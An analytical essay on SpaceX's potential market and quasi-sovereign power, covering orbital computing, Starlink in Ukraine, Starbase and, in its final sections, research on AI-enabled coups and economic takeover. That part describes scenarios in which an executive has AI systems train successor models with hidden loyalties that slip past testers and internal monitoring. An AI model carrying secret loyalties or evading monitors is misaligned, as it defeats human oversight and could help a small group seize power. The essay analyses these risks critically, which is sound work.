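Yglesias compares SpaceX to nineteenth-century American railways, which Congress stopped from giving favoured customers special deals, and he wants similar rules for launch. SpaceX's plans partly support his argument. The company expects its launch business to let it switch on the best hardware "before our competitors without such access". It treats its competitors' lack of access as an advantage, though this is not the same as planning to refuse them launches.

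Some readers of the essay replied that no market for orbital computing exists and that nobody has plans that SpaceX could block. The second objection now looks wrong, because Google and Starcloud are both working on orbital computing and neither has its own rockets. Blue Origin has also proposed an orbital data centre, but it can launch on its own New Glenn rocket.

New Glenn is not yet a substitute for Starship. It first landed a booster in November 2025, but it carries 45 tonnes to low orbit, compared with 150 to 200 for Starship. Forethought also reports that Blue Origin has shelved work on a reusable upper stage. A larger version of New Glenn, carrying more than 70 tonnes, may fly in 2027. China's Long March 9 should lift 150 tonnes but will probably not fly until 2030 to 2033 at the earliest. Forethought estimated that the closest competitors were three to five years behind.

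The value of a lead that long depends on how much SpaceX can launch before it ends. On Forethought's fast path, SpaceX could have up to 100 gigawatts working in orbit before anyone else had a comparable rocket. On the slow path, competitors could arrive while orbital computing was still a sideline. The lead would also shrink as SpaceX's satellites wore out. Railway track lasts for decades, but the satellites would have to be replaced after about five years, and by then others might be launching too. Yglesias himself doubts that launch is a natural monopoly and would consider relaxing the rules if three or four viable companies emerged.

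The argument also holds only if orbit is a much better place for computing than the ground, and the cost estimates don't show that. Even in Forethought's most favourable case for orbit, with launch at $50 per kilogram, a developer that SpaceX shut out of orbit would pay 21% to 24% more for the same computing on the ground. That would reduce its profits, but companies that already spend tens of billions of dollars a year on hardware could probably absorb the extra cost.

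Exclusion from orbit would do far more damage if developers could not build on the ground at a reasonable price. Slow Boring argues that developers use the easiest sites first, so permits and local opposition will be a bigger obstacle in 2028 than in 2026, and bigger still in 2030. If usable sites on the ground ran out, developers could expand only in orbit, and SpaceX would decide which of them could do so. SpaceX warns its investors that advances in nuclear power or other energy on Earth could instead make its orbital computing much less viable.

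Suppose that orbit does save a competitor $6.5 billion per gigawatt, the gap between Forethought's cheapest orbital and ground-based options. SpaceX could charge nearly that much above its own costs to launch each gigawatt, and the competitor would still accept. SpaceX would keep most of the saving without refusing to launch for anyone. Refusing would earn it more only if weakening a competitor raised the profits of SpaceX's own AI business, which is doubtful while Grok is a minor product. About 117 million people used Grok's features in March 2026, compared with roughly a billion users for OpenAI's products. If SpaceX crippled Anthropic, many of Anthropic's customers would presumably go to OpenAI or Google.

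SpaceX's record fits this reasoning. When Russia stopped launching satellites for OneWeb in 2022, SpaceX took over some of the launches, although OneWeb competes with Starlink. SpaceX has also launched satellites for Amazon's broadband network, another competitor, and the first satellite from Starcloud, a potential competitor in orbital computing.

That record comes from Falcon, a mature rocket that flies several times a week. Starship launches may be scarce for years, and SpaceX could then keep a competitor waiting without explicitly refusing it. The 145 launches a year that Forethought takes as the permitted maximum would lift about half a gigawatt, and SpaceX could fill them with its own satellites, of which it wants to launch a million. A competitor at the back of the queue would find it hard to prove discrimination, even if Musk had ordered it.

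A company that leads in orbital computing might still not lead in AI. If van Berkel is right that frontier training will stay on the ground, other developers could keep training better models there. SpaceX counters that cheaper inference attracts more users and frees money for more frequent training, which improves the models and attracts still more users. Reasoning models strengthen this argument because extra inference directly improves their answers.

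But SpaceX's experience suggests that compute alone is not enough to succeed in AI. It believes its AI training clusters are the largest on Earth. Its AI business lost $6.4 billion in 2025, probably ranked last of the five developers in Epoch's comparison, and then rented hundreds of thousands of chips to two of the other four. Those two evidently expected to earn more from the chips than they paid in rent.

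The dependence on chips affects all four steps. A company that SpaceX kept out of orbit would still want chips for its data centres on the ground, and would bid against SpaceX for them. Google could fall back on its own chip designs. SpaceX would need Nvidia to sell it a very large share of its output, leaving less for customers that Nvidia has good reason to keep. Terafab could remove this obstacle, so its progress matters at least as much to the foreclosure argument as Starship's.

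### How much of this needs space

Much of the concern about SpaceX also applies to companies that don't launch rockets. Google designs chips, owns more AI compute than anyone else, develops frontier models and rents computing to Anthropic. If computing ran short, Google could put its own models first, just as SpaceX could. Nvidia sells chips to most of the leading developers and can decide who gets the newest ones first. Meta, another of the five largest owners of compute, is controlled by one person, as SpaceX is, because Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes.

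A supplier's control over a customer depends on how many alternatives the customer has. Anthropic can rent computing from Google, Amazon, Microsoft or SpaceX, which limits the control each has over it. Only SpaceX could put a gigawatt of computing in orbit for a developer, and that will probably remain true for several years. This matters little for now, because the developer can build the same capacity in Texas. If sites on Earth ran out before other companies had comparable rockets, SpaceX could limit how fast every other developer grew. Nvidia and TSMC can already do that, whether their chips are used on Earth or in orbit.

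## When a company's power resembles a state's

A company that can limit how fast its competitors grow has market power, and governments have more than a century of practice in dealing with that. The argument about orbit makes a stronger claim: that a company could hold quasi-sovereign power, meaning power of a kind that states normally hold. People often use such phrases for any company that is very rich. Five tests make the idea more precise:

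1. Rules: does the company make rules that people must obey because they can't realistically leave?
2. Force: does it use force, or can it withhold something that an army or police force needs in order to fight?
3. Diplomacy: do governments have to bargain with it as they would with another state?
4. Territory: does it govern a place and the people who live there?
5. No superior: is it free of any authority that could overrule it and make the decision stick?

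Wealth alone doesn't meet any of these tests. A billionaire who could afford an army but doesn't have one fails the force test. A monopoly can overcharge its customers but can't arrest them. A lobbyist who gets a law changed has influenced the government, but the government still made the law.

Delegated public authority is harder to distinguish from sovereignty. A private prison uses force on its inmates every day, but the state can cancel its contract and prosecute its guards. Such a company would become quasi-sovereign if the state could no longer take the power back. The last test therefore has a legal part (jurisdiction) and a practical part (control), and a company can pass one and fail the other.

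### The English East India Company

The East India Company passed the first four tests. Elizabeth I chartered it in 1600 to trade in Asia, and later charters allowed it to coin money, hold courts and make war on non-Christian rulers. In 1765 the Mughal emperor gave it the right to collect Bengal's taxes. By the early nineteenth century it had an army of about 200,000 men and was making treaties with Indian princes.

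The historian Philip Stern argues in *The Company-State* (2011) that the East India Company was a government long before it won the Battle of Plassey in 1757, the victory after which it is usually said to have stumbled from trade into government. In seventeenth-century settlements such as Madras and Bombay, it already taxed residents, ran courts and kept garrisons. Its authority came from grants by Asian rulers as well as from its English charter.

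Andrew Phillips and J. C. Sharman compare several such companies in *Outsourcing Empire* (2020). They argue that European states wanted trade and influence overseas but lacked the money and administrative reach to get them, so they lent sovereign powers to investors who would bear the risk. The arrangement lost its appeal as states became more capable and came to see war and government as public responsibilities.

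Part of this explanation fits SpaceX. The US government has had no vehicle of its own for taking crews to the International Space Station since the Space Shuttle retired in 2011, and it pays SpaceX to take them. But it has not authorised SpaceX to fight wars or sign treaties.

Parliament took 85 years to bring the Company fully under control. Parliament got its chance in 1772, when the Company ran short of cash and asked for a loan. The Regulating Act of 1773 created a Governor-General and council for Bengal, named the first holders of those posts, provided for a royal court in Calcutta and made the directors show ministers their correspondence from India. Pitt's India Act of 1784 added a Board of Control, through which ministers could direct the Company's civil, military and tax affairs while it kept its trade and most of its appointments. After the Indian rebellion of 1857, the Government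 of India Act of 1858 transferred the Company's territories and army to the Crown.

For much of that time, Parliament had more authority than practical control. The 1784 Act forbade the Governor-General to start a war without orders from London, except in defence. But a letter could take six months to arrive, and Richard Wellesley, Governor-General from 1798 to 1805, fought a series of wars and annexed large territories. The government's real leverage was in London, where the directors lived, the Company borrowed money and its charter came up for renewal every twenty years.

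### Starlink in Ukraine

Ukraine's army has relied on SpaceX's Starlink satellites since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. Units use Starlink, which is hard to jam, to communicate and fly drones. This reliance makes SpaceX, which has no army, the best modern case for the force test, although the evidence is uneven.

In the best-established incident, from September 2022, Musk refused a Ukrainian request to provide Starlink coverage for a planned attack on Russian ships at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. Walter Isaacson wrote in his 2023 biography of Musk that he had ordered existing coverage there to be disabled. Musk replied that there had never been any coverage, and Isaacson later conceded that his account was flawed. In both men's accounts, a private citizen decided whether a military operation would have communications.

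A second incident that month is disputed. According to The Asian Age's *Musk shuts down Starlink service as Ukraine reclaimed territory* (2025), a reprint of a Reuters investigation, three people familiar with the order said Musk told a senior engineer to cut coverage in areas including Kherson, which Ukraine was trying to retake. Staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals. Drones lost contact, artillery units struggled to aim, and a Ukrainian military official said the encirclement of Russian troops at Beryslav failed as a result. Ukraine later took the town.

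The shutdown probably happened, though Reuters could not establish exactly when it began, how long it lasted or why Musk ordered it. Its anonymous sources, who include people inside SpaceX and people who lost their connection at the front, believed he feared nuclear retaliation by Russia. SpaceX called the report inaccurate without identifying an error. Zadorozhnyy, in *Musk ordered Starlink shutdown during Ukraine's 2022 Kherson counteroffensive, Reuters reports*, recalls Musk's written statement in March 2025 that Starlink "will never turn off its terminals". Reuters added in October 2026 that the order had surprised White House officials, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Biden and Trump administrations earlier asked SpaceX to enable or disable Starlink*.

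Under later contracts, SpaceX owed the service to the US government, at least on paper, and Musk was no longer free to treat it as a gift. SpaceX had at first supplied Ukraine through private donations and a contract with a US aid agency, according to SBS's *'Ignorance and a big ego'* (2023), and in June 2023 the Pentagon said it was buying Starlink services for Ukraine. By December 2024 Ukraine's forces also had access to Starshield, SpaceX's version for governments and militaries. Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026) reports that the current Starshield contract runs until April 2027 and that Germany pays for it.

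In early 2026 SpaceX cut off Russian forces' access to Starlink in Ukraine. Russian troops had been getting terminals through third countries, and by late 2025 they were fitting them to drones that could strike 80 kilometres behind the front, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). At Kyiv's request, SpaceX first made terminals stop working above 75 kilometres per hour. From 1 February it switched off every terminal in Ukraine not on a list approved by the country's defence ministry. The Institute for the Study of War judged that the block was already reducing Russia's ability to hit Ukrainian supply lines. The Star (2026) reported some evidence of Russian retreats east of Zaporizhzhia but said it was too early to assess the effect.

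Ukraine's military had special Starshield accounts that were exempt from the speed limit. On the night of 14 October 2026, without warning, those accounts began losing connection on fast-moving drones. Units reported cut-offs at 72 to 161 kilometres per hour, and some cancelled missions, according to Free Press Journal's *Ukraine Says SpaceX Capped Starlink For Its Military, Disrupting Drone Missions*.

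Nobody has established who gave the order. Reuters, citing US and Western officials, reported that it came from inside the White House. The Wall Street Journal attributed it to Musk, as did CBS News' *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say*. Trump said he had not made the decision, and his secretaries of state and defence denied that the administration was involved, but Vice President JD Vance hinted that the White House had coordinated with Musk.

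According to KSL's *Musk says he was behind Starlink speed restriction*, Musk said on 24 October that SpaceX had restricted commercial Starlink because Ukraine was using it for "offensive drone strikes", which broke its terms of service, but that the US government controlled Starshield. The Vanguard USA's *Musk says SpaceX throttled Starlink as Ukraine speeds return* (2026) reports both his position and the reply from Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian presidential adviser. Beskrestnov said Ukraine could not have used commercial terminals for such strikes because they were already limited to 70–90 kilometres per hour and did not work in Russia. Musk's explanation also leaves the main complaint unanswered, since Ukraine's forces depended on Starshield accounts.

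US President Donald Trump telephoned Musk on 21 October and urged him to lift the limits, according to a Wall Street Journal account cited in IBTimes UK's *'He Put It Back'*. By 24 October the limits had ended, and Ukraine was recording stable connections above 400 kilometres per hour. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, said on 12 November that the cut-offs had returned, but SpaceX called his claim false.

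The implications for private power depend on who gave the order. If the White House did, SpaceX was carrying out American foreign policy, and the episode shows Ukraine's dependence on the United States. If Musk did, one man weakened an allied army in wartime by altering a service that his own government had bought. Either way, Ukraine could not restore the connection itself, and its defence minister credited diplomacy with Washington for getting it back.

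American oversight has so far been weak. Staff of the House intelligence committee repeatedly asked SpaceX for a briefing and got no substantive response, according to a letter from Jim Himes, the committee's senior Democrat, reported in The Vanguard USA's *Himes Says Starshield Cuts Put SpaceX Contracts in Question* (2026). The Pentagon's inspector general declined to investigate the disruption, calling it a contractual matter for the Air Force and Space Force, according to ABC News' *Pentagon inspector general declines to investigate Starlink disruptions in Ukraine* (2026). Himes, who will chair the committee from January 2027, has warned that it cannot approve money for government systems that the government does not fully control, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *ΗΠΑ* (2026). The threat is serious for a company with about $22 billion in federal contracts, but Congress has not yet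 carried it out.

The diplomacy test gives a mixed result too. Six former senior officials told Reuters that the Biden and Trump administrations had asked SpaceX several times to turn Starlink on or off abroad, according to NDTV's *US Asked Musk For Years To Alter Starlink Service In Ukraine*. Biden's officials shared intelligence about terminals used by the Houthis in Yemen and Hezbollah in Lebanon, and SpaceX deactivated at least some of them. The use of requests suggests that the government either lacked a quick way to compel the company or preferred not to use one. But governments also ask favours of banks and airlines, so a request alone is weak evidence that a company deals with them as an equal.

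Musk's quarrel with Trump in 2025 came closer to bargaining between equals. Trump threatened to end Musk's government contracts, and Musk threatened to retire the spacecraft that carries NASA's astronauts. NASA's lawyers felt they had to work out whether a social media post counted as notice to terminate a contract. Musk soon withdrew his threat. Each side could hurt the other badly. The same is true of many companies and their largest customer, but few of those companies can strand a government's space programme.

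### Starbase, the company town

Starbase is the one place where SpaceX comes close to governing territory. The community around the launch site became a city in 2025, after residents voted to incorporate. AI policy essayist Leicht (2026) describes a city of 1.5 square miles with about 500 residents, more than 4,000 SpaceX workers and a SpaceX executive as mayor. He calls it about as sovereign a facility as anyone could build inside the United States.

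Starbase has some ordinary local government services, including a volunteer fire department. In September 2025, it signed agreements for Cameron County's deputies to police its streets and for the county to jail anyone arrested there, according to *Starbase hires Cameron County to police its streets and jail its offenders* (Alamalhodaei, 2025). The patrol agreement later collapsed, and the city began forming its own police department while continuing to use the county's jail, according to Particle.news' *Starbase Proposes Municipal Court, Accelerating Shift to Local Policing*.

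In February 2026, Starbase's administrator proposed a municipal court with a part-time judge and prosecutor. The mayor would serve as judge until the city appointed one, according to *SpaceX’s Starbase city is getting its own court* (O'Kane, 2026). A SpaceX executive would then both run the city and try people who broke its ordinances. That is a bad arrangement, but Texas municipal courts mostly handle traffic offences and other minor cases that end in a fine. Serious crimes in Starbase would go to a county or state court.

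The most contested power is over Boca Chica Beach, which SpaceX needs empty during launches. The county used to decide when to close the beach, but in 2025 Texas legislators gave Starbase authority to close it temporarily, over the objections of local activists (Texas Tribune, 2025). An earlier bill would have let the county keep control of closures on Friday afternoons and weekends, according to the Texas Tribune's *South Texas county leaders will lose some authority over SpaceX launches* (2025). SpaceX's federal licence allowed up to 500 hours of closures a year, plus 300 for dealing with anomalies. State law bans closures around certain holidays.

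In 2021, two environmental groups and the Carrizo Comecrudo Tribe sued the county and the state's land office over the beach closures. In a brief filed in March 2026, the South Texas Environmental Justice Network (2026) argued that the closures violate Texans' constitutional right to use the beach, and that a federal launch licence doesn't override that right. If the courts agree, they could limit a power that the legislature gave the city.

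Starbase also enforces dune protection on its part of the beach, but only because Cameron County delegated the job, and the city must follow state beach law. KRGV reports that the county made the city promise not to use the arrangement to restrict public access. A Texas city this small has only the powers that state law gives it, and Starbase has no authority over rocket launches, which the FAA licenses.

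A resident who works for SpaceX, lives in housing it owns and answers to a city government run by its executives may still find it hard to object to anything. This concentration of power over a few hundred people resembles nineteenth-century American mining and mill towns more than the East India Company's rule in Bengal.

### Are technology companies sovereign?

*The Technopolar Moment* (2021), a Foreign Affairs essay by the political scientist Ian Bremmer, makes the best-known case that technology companies exercise a form of sovereignty over digital space. People now do much of their work, shopping and arguing in digital spaces that a few companies built. Those companies decide what is allowed there and enforce their rules through software, often faster than any government could. In January 2021, for example, Facebook and Twitter suspended Trump's accounts while he was still president,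 without an order from any court or legislature.

In 2017 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that the technology industry should become a "digital Switzerland". In *Digital Switzerlands* (2019), the law professor Kristen Eichensehr distinguished the idea that technology companies are governments' equals, not their subordinates, from the idea that they are neutral. She took the first seriously as a description of how some companies behave, and she thought that users could gain when a strong company resists a government. But the companies are unelected, and those that value their neutrality may also stand by while a government attacks their users.

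Musk made a claim of this sort about Starlink in October, when he wrote that it could support military infrastructure but not offensive strikes "that make it fair game to be struck back". A neutral state must treat both sides in a war alike, but SpaceX cut off Russian terminals at Kyiv's request and supplies Ukraine's army under American contracts.

Stephen Walt, a scholar of international relations, replied to Bremmer in *Big Tech Won't Remake the Global Order* (2021). He argued that governments still control territory, armies, taxes and police, and can force companies to obey when they choose. China had done so in November 2020, when its regulators halted the stock-market listing of the payments company Ant Group two days before trading was due to begin. Ant's founder, Jack Ma, had criticised the regulators in public shortly before, and he largely disappeared from view for months. On this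 account, companies have as much freedom as governments allow them, and they depend on government-run courts to uphold property law, limited liability and contracts.

The Space Review's *Space race or space divide* describes the companies that want to put AI in orbit as accountable only to their shareholders. But the same essay reports that, under pressure from the American government, commercial satellite operators stopped selling images of the conflict between Iran and the United States. Those operators were evidently accountable to Washington, though not to the foreign customers who lost the images.

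Bremmer and Walt are partly answering different questions. Bremmer looks at who makes day-to-day decisions, and Walt at who would win a serious confrontation. A company can make thousands of consequential decisions that no official reviews and still give way when a president intervenes. Walt's answer is less reassuring to anyone harmed before then, and it assumes that the government wants to intervene. Bremmer has since moved towards this second concern, warning in *The Technopolar Paradox* (2025) about technology companies and the state combining their power, in which case neither would check the other.

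Walt's case is also strongest when the government is the company's own or has a market too large for the company to abandon. Ukraine had a legal government, a large army and an urgent need, but it still had to ask SpaceX for what it needed, so whether a government has authority over the company depends on the country.

### Scoring today's companies

Applied to the present, the tests give these results, with the East India Company for comparison:

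| Test | East India Company, about 1770 | SpaceX, late 2026 | Leading AI developers, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Yes: laws and taxes for millions | Partly: terms of service, with few alternatives at a front line | Weakly: usage policies, but users can switch |
| Force | Yes: its own army | Partly: can withhold communications that an army needs | Weakly: militaries use their models but have other suppliers |
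| Diplomacy | Yes: wars and treaties | Partly: governments ask and bargain | Partly: they bargain but can lose |
| Territory | Yes: Bengal | Barely: one small town under Texas law | No |
| No superior, in law | No: English charter | No: American law | No: the law of their home country |
| No superior, in practice | Largely: months from London | Partly: Ukraine could not compel it, and Washington has more leverage | No: chips and staff are within reach |

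The entries for AI developers are based on weaker evidence than those for SpaceX, because no developer is known to have cut off an army during a battle. The clearest confrontation so far was between Anthropic and the Pentagon. A developer can refuse a government's terms, but the government can penalize it for refusing. Leicht cites the Pentagon's power to label a supplier a supply-chain risk as an example of how much leverage officials still have over AI companies.

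These scores could change even if no computing moves to orbit. If armies came to depend on one company's models as Ukraine depends on Starlink, that company would score much higher on the force test, whether its chips were in Texas or in orbit. Orbital computing would barely raise a company's score on territory, since nobody lives on the satellites. It would also leave the legal half of the last test unchanged if Leicht is right that American companies and satellites launched from American sites will remain subject to American law.

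Orbit would make a difference to the practical half. Leicht argues that a government would have no building to enter or power line to cut, so unless it had required a means of remote shutdown before launch, it would have to rely on the company obeying an injunction or try to shoot down the satellites. States, counties and cities would lose even more control than Washington, because many of them can now put pressure on a data centre within their borders. Control would move to the few federal agencies that license launches and radio links, and to the places that host launch sites, such as Starbase.

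## Whether control of AI could let one company overpower governments

Walt argues that governments win serious confrontations with companies because governments have armies and police and can collect taxes. Some AI researchers think that very capable AI could cancel out those advantages. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), describes the extreme case using the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "decisive strategic advantage", which means a lead, in technology and otherwise, large enough for "complete world domination".

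A company could escape government control by taking over its own government, or by growing so strong that no government dared to confront it. Researchers have described three ways this might happen: the company could seize power from inside a state, outgrow every state economically, or capture resources in space early. All three scenarios assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do practically any mental work a person can.

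### Seizing a state from inside

Rulers depend on other people. A president who wants to close parliament needs officers to pass on the order, soldiers to carry it out and officials to keep the country running the next day, and any of them can refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow to seize power, but elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

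*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could remove this check by doing the work of the people who might refuse. It describes three dangers:

1. A leader deploys AI that obeys him personally, whatever the law requires.
2. A developer trains AI to be secretly loyal to one person or group.
3. A small group has exclusive access to the best systems, and can plan, hack, persuade or design weapons better than anyone who might stop it.

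If ten thousand soldiers are ordered to fire on a crowd, some will probably refuse, and their refusal may spread. Ten thousand drones running the same model will mostly respond to an order in the same way, so whoever trained the model has in effect decided for all of them. This can also benefit the public, because every drone will reject unlawful orders if the developer successfully trains the model to do so. The check on unlawful orders then depends on a few people who train and inspect models, instead of thousands of soldiers and officials.

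A company has no army, so it would most likely rely on AI systems with secret loyalties. In one scenario from *AI-Enabled Coups*, a chief executive tells the company's AI systems, which by then do most of its research, to make the next model secretly loyal to him. That model helps build its successors and makes them loyal to him too. The armed forces eventually buy military systems that run on one of these successors, and he uses those systems to seize power. He might not need many of them, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army did not intervene.

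Each step could fail. Employees might notice what the AI was doing, or testers might find the hidden loyalty. An army might buy from several suppliers, or keep its weapons under human command.

The first of these safeguards weakens as AI takes over more of the research. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic estimates that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. AI "leads" when it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. This is one level below full autonomy on Epoch AI's scale, and Anthropic says Claude has not reached full autonomy in any area it measured.

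The figure is rough. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026), Anthropic derived it from its own Slack messages and other internal records, and acknowledges that no standard method exists and that using AI to assess AI's work is risky. But even if the true share were half as large, it would have grown very quickly.

Anthropic's figures on monitoring are more relevant to secret loyalties. In August, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform. Software checks every action before the agent carries it out, and a second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review. Only about 50 cases a week reach a human. Mint describes the system as designed to catch threats from the agents. It may do that well, but it would be much less useful against a chief executive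 who controlled both the agents and the monitoring software.

A company may struggle to keep exclusive access to powerful AI. *How should we update on AI enabled coups post Mythos* predicts that competitors will soon match Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, and that models anyone can download will then do the same. That would end any one company's monopoly. The essay also argues that such tools help small conspiracies, because a few people could use them to disable important digital systems at a critical moment. If so, coups might become more likely even as the company with the most compute lost its advantage.

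Heads of government also have an easier path to a coup than chief executives do. *The easiest pathway to control is through executive power* points out that Hitler, Putin, Orbán and Erdoğan all hollowed out electoral systems by quasi-legal means, without using the army. A leader who did this today could use AI to make the change permanent. A chief executive would have to secretly acquire the authority that a president already has. On this argument, a company is more dangerous as a supplier to a president who wants to keep power than as a rival to one.

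Building a secret loyalty into a model requires control of how the model is trained, and probably not much more compute than the training would take anyway. Exclusive access requires enough compute to stay ahead of competitors, which favours whoever owns the most compute. Neither requires hardware in orbit, which would help the plotters only if a government tried to switch off their AI during the coup and could not reach the hardware.

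### Growing faster than everyone else

Davidson's essay is mainly about a country that comes to dominate others peacefully, by outgrowing them. Ordinary economic growth doesn't produce this result. If two countries both grow at 3% a year, the larger stays ahead by the same proportion. After AGI, though, a country could spend its output on more AI and robots, which would add to its workforce and so to its output. Davidson expects growth to get faster as the economy gets bigger, and illustrates this with the equation

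$$Y(t) = \frac{Y_0}{1 - kY_0t}$$

where $Y_0$ is output at the start, $t$ is time and $k$ is a constant. An economy that follows this equation grows at a rate of $kY$, so one that is twice as large grows twice as fast.

Suppose an economy's growth rate is proportional to its output, and one country starts with 60% of world output and grows at 3% a year. The rest of the world, treated as a single economy, then starts at 2%. The leader has 86% of world output after 30 years and 98% after 33. Soon after that the model gives infinite output, so it can only describe a limited period.

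The example leaves out trade. If countries trade freely, the size of the whole trading bloc determines how fast its members grow, and a leader can outgrow everyone else only if it starts with more than half of world output. The United States has about a quarter. Davidson draws an analogy with Britain's rise during the industrial revolution and thinks a lead in AI could raise this share to around 70%. The leader would then have to be willing to cut back its trade, which would be very costly in the short term because no country makes everything it needs.

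Economists also disagree about whether a bigger economy would really grow faster. Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* objects that the forecasts depend on "knife edge conditions". Once AI can replace all human labour, output in a simple model depends only on capital, which includes the AI and the robots:

$$Y = AK^{\alpha}$$

Here $K$ is the amount of capital and $A$ is the level of technology. If the economy reinvests a fixed share of its output, growth is steady when $\alpha$ is exactly 1 and accelerates without limit when $\alpha$ is above 1. When $\alpha$ is even slightly below 1, growth gradually slows, and smaller economies with the same technology catch up. The Foundation thinks diminishing returns will set in, as they usually do.

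This is a strong objection to the idea that a lead must widen over decades, but a weaker one to the idea of a short burst of growth. If $\alpha$ were 0.95, an economy could increase its capital 500-fold and still be growing about three quarters as fast as when it began. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, whose forecasts the Foundation also criticises, called explosive growth plausible in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) but thought high confidence unwarranted, partly because of possible regulation and physical bottlenecks.

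### Could one company do it?

In an appendix, Davidson asks whether a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. It would first need a monopoly on frontier AI. It might gain one by being the first to automate AI research, using the resulting lead to attract investment, and buying up the vast majority of the world's AI compute. It would then control nearly all of the best mental labour, but would still need factories, robots and power stations to turn that labour into goods.

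The company couldn't simply buy these, because Davidson puts the productive capital of the rest of the world at about $400 trillion. He supposes instead that it acquires $1 trillion of machinery that can build more of itself, and then has nine months before another company catches up in AI. If the machinery doubles every month, the result in trillions of dollars is

$$1 \times 2^9 = 512$$

and the company owns more than everyone else combined. The result depends heavily on the doubling time:

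| Doubling time | Company's capital after nine months | Time to exceed $400 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $512 trillion | 8.6 months |
| 2 months | $23 trillion | 17 months |
| 3 months | $8 trillion | 26 months |
| 6 months | $2.8 trillion | 4.3 years |
| 1 year | $1.7 trillion | 8.6 years |

The bottom row gives estimates for the period soon after AGI. Davidson and Hadshar argue in *The industrial explosion* that fully automated factories could replicate themselves about once a year with current physical technology. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* reaches a similar figure by using the US government's input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other, to estimate how fast industry could expand if machines did all the work. Forethought's *How fast is post AGI growth*, an interview about that research, gives annual doubling as the result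 even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation. Annual doubling would transform the world economy, but after nine months the company would have less than 0.5% as much capital as everyone else.

Other assumptions in the calculation also favor the company. A trillion dollars is more than 50 times SpaceX's 2025 revenue, and the calculation assumes that nobody else's capital grows. If the rest of the world's capital grew at a rate that doubled it every year, it would reach about $670 trillion over the same nine months, and the company would fall short even if its own capital doubled every month.

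Davidson originally called this outcome plausible but unlikely. In the online discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, a reader asked why he had estimated the doubling time for the moment AGI arrives. AI could keep improving rapidly after that through a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design better AI systems without needing more chips. The reader added that the first doubling could take as long as 2.4 months if growth then sped up enough.

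Davidson agreed that the nine months should start when the software explosion runs out of steam, since other companies can catch up in AI only after that. By then the leading company would have much better AI and more experience with robots. He suggested modelling the rate at which its physical technology improves as

$$g_A = (K^aC^b)^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}, \qquad a + b = 1$$

where $K$ is the physical capital produced, $C$ is mental labour and $A$ is the current level of technology. The exponent $\lambda$ represents the benefit of doing research in sequence and $\beta$ the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. If $a$ is large, people and machines learn mostly by building things, and the rest of the world learns faster because it builds more. If $b$ is large, a company with better AI can learn more from each robot it makes. Nobody knows these values for an economy run by AI.

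In the scenario Davidson now considers most plausible for the company, it has a six-month lead and $250 billion of capital that doubles in about a month at first and then in less and less time. The doubling time has to fall because, if it stayed at one month, $250 billion would grow to only $16 trillion in six months, or 4% of what the rest of the world has. Davidson now thinks a company is more likely to succeed than he first did, but he would "still bet against the lab".

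### Copying, bargaining and force

A leading company would also have to stop others from copying it. Davidson considers the difficulty of preventing copying the best objection to the idea that one country could outgrow the rest of the world. Competitors can take a robot apart, or train their own AI on the answers of a model they pay to use. OpenAI's announcement of its reasoning model o1 made similar systems much easier to build, even though others had only seen what it could do. To prevent copying, a government would have to stop its own companies from making profitable sales abroad. A single company could decide not to sell, but it would give up revenue it needed to buy machinery.

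Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the *AI 2027* forecast of very rapid AI progress, replied in the *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* discussion that people copy technology at human speed. If the leader's technology advanced 100 times faster than normal, a German manufacturer would still take months or years to copy a robot, which would be obsolete by then. Davidson answered that the manufacturer would have powerful AI too, perhaps rented from an American company. Who is right depends on whether others get comparable AI before the leader is too far ahead. A company that owned most of the world's chips could delay their access to it, and this is the clearest way that compute strengthens the economic argument.

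Other companies could also demand a large share of the profits. A developer that wanted better chips would benefit enormously from ASML's knowledge of lithography, but ASML could wait six months and work with the next developer instead. Kokotajlo thinks superhuman AI would get round this by buying ASML, winning over its suppliers or stealing its data. Davidson doubts that hacking would work, because some of the knowledge is on computers with no internet connection and some is in engineers' heads. Starting from ASML's suppliers would waste months of a short lead. He concedes that ASML would have little bargaining power if the leader could sabotage every other AI project for years.

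Governments would probably act before any of this was finished. Any country where the company had factories could tax or seize them, and its home government would have reason to fear a private owner with that much industry. Davidson expects the company to lobby, fight antitrust cases and try to make officials dependent on its services. Those tactics might delay a government for the few months needed in the fastest scenario. With annual doubling, they would have to work for more than eight years, through at least two American presidential elections.

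Even a company that succeeded might not be able to dominate governments. Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, objected in an exchange with Davidson that the American economy is 15 times as large as Russia's and 1,000 times as large as North Korea's, yet the United States cannot dominate either country because both have nuclear weapons. Economic growth would not change this as long as they could still retaliate after an attack.

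Davidson admitted that his essay had overlooked this, but argued that such a large economic lead would eventually produce the technology to destroy a country's ability to retaliate. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, he and the philosopher William MacAskill discuss how twice a competitor's GDP could amount to a 30-year lead in technology. That might win a conventional war, but disarming a nuclear power is much harder, because an attacker that missed even one missile submarine could lose several cities.

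Nuclear deterrence protects foreign governments better than it protects the company's home government, because no president would use nuclear weapons against a company in Texas. But a president also has less need of them, since the police can arrest the company's managers.

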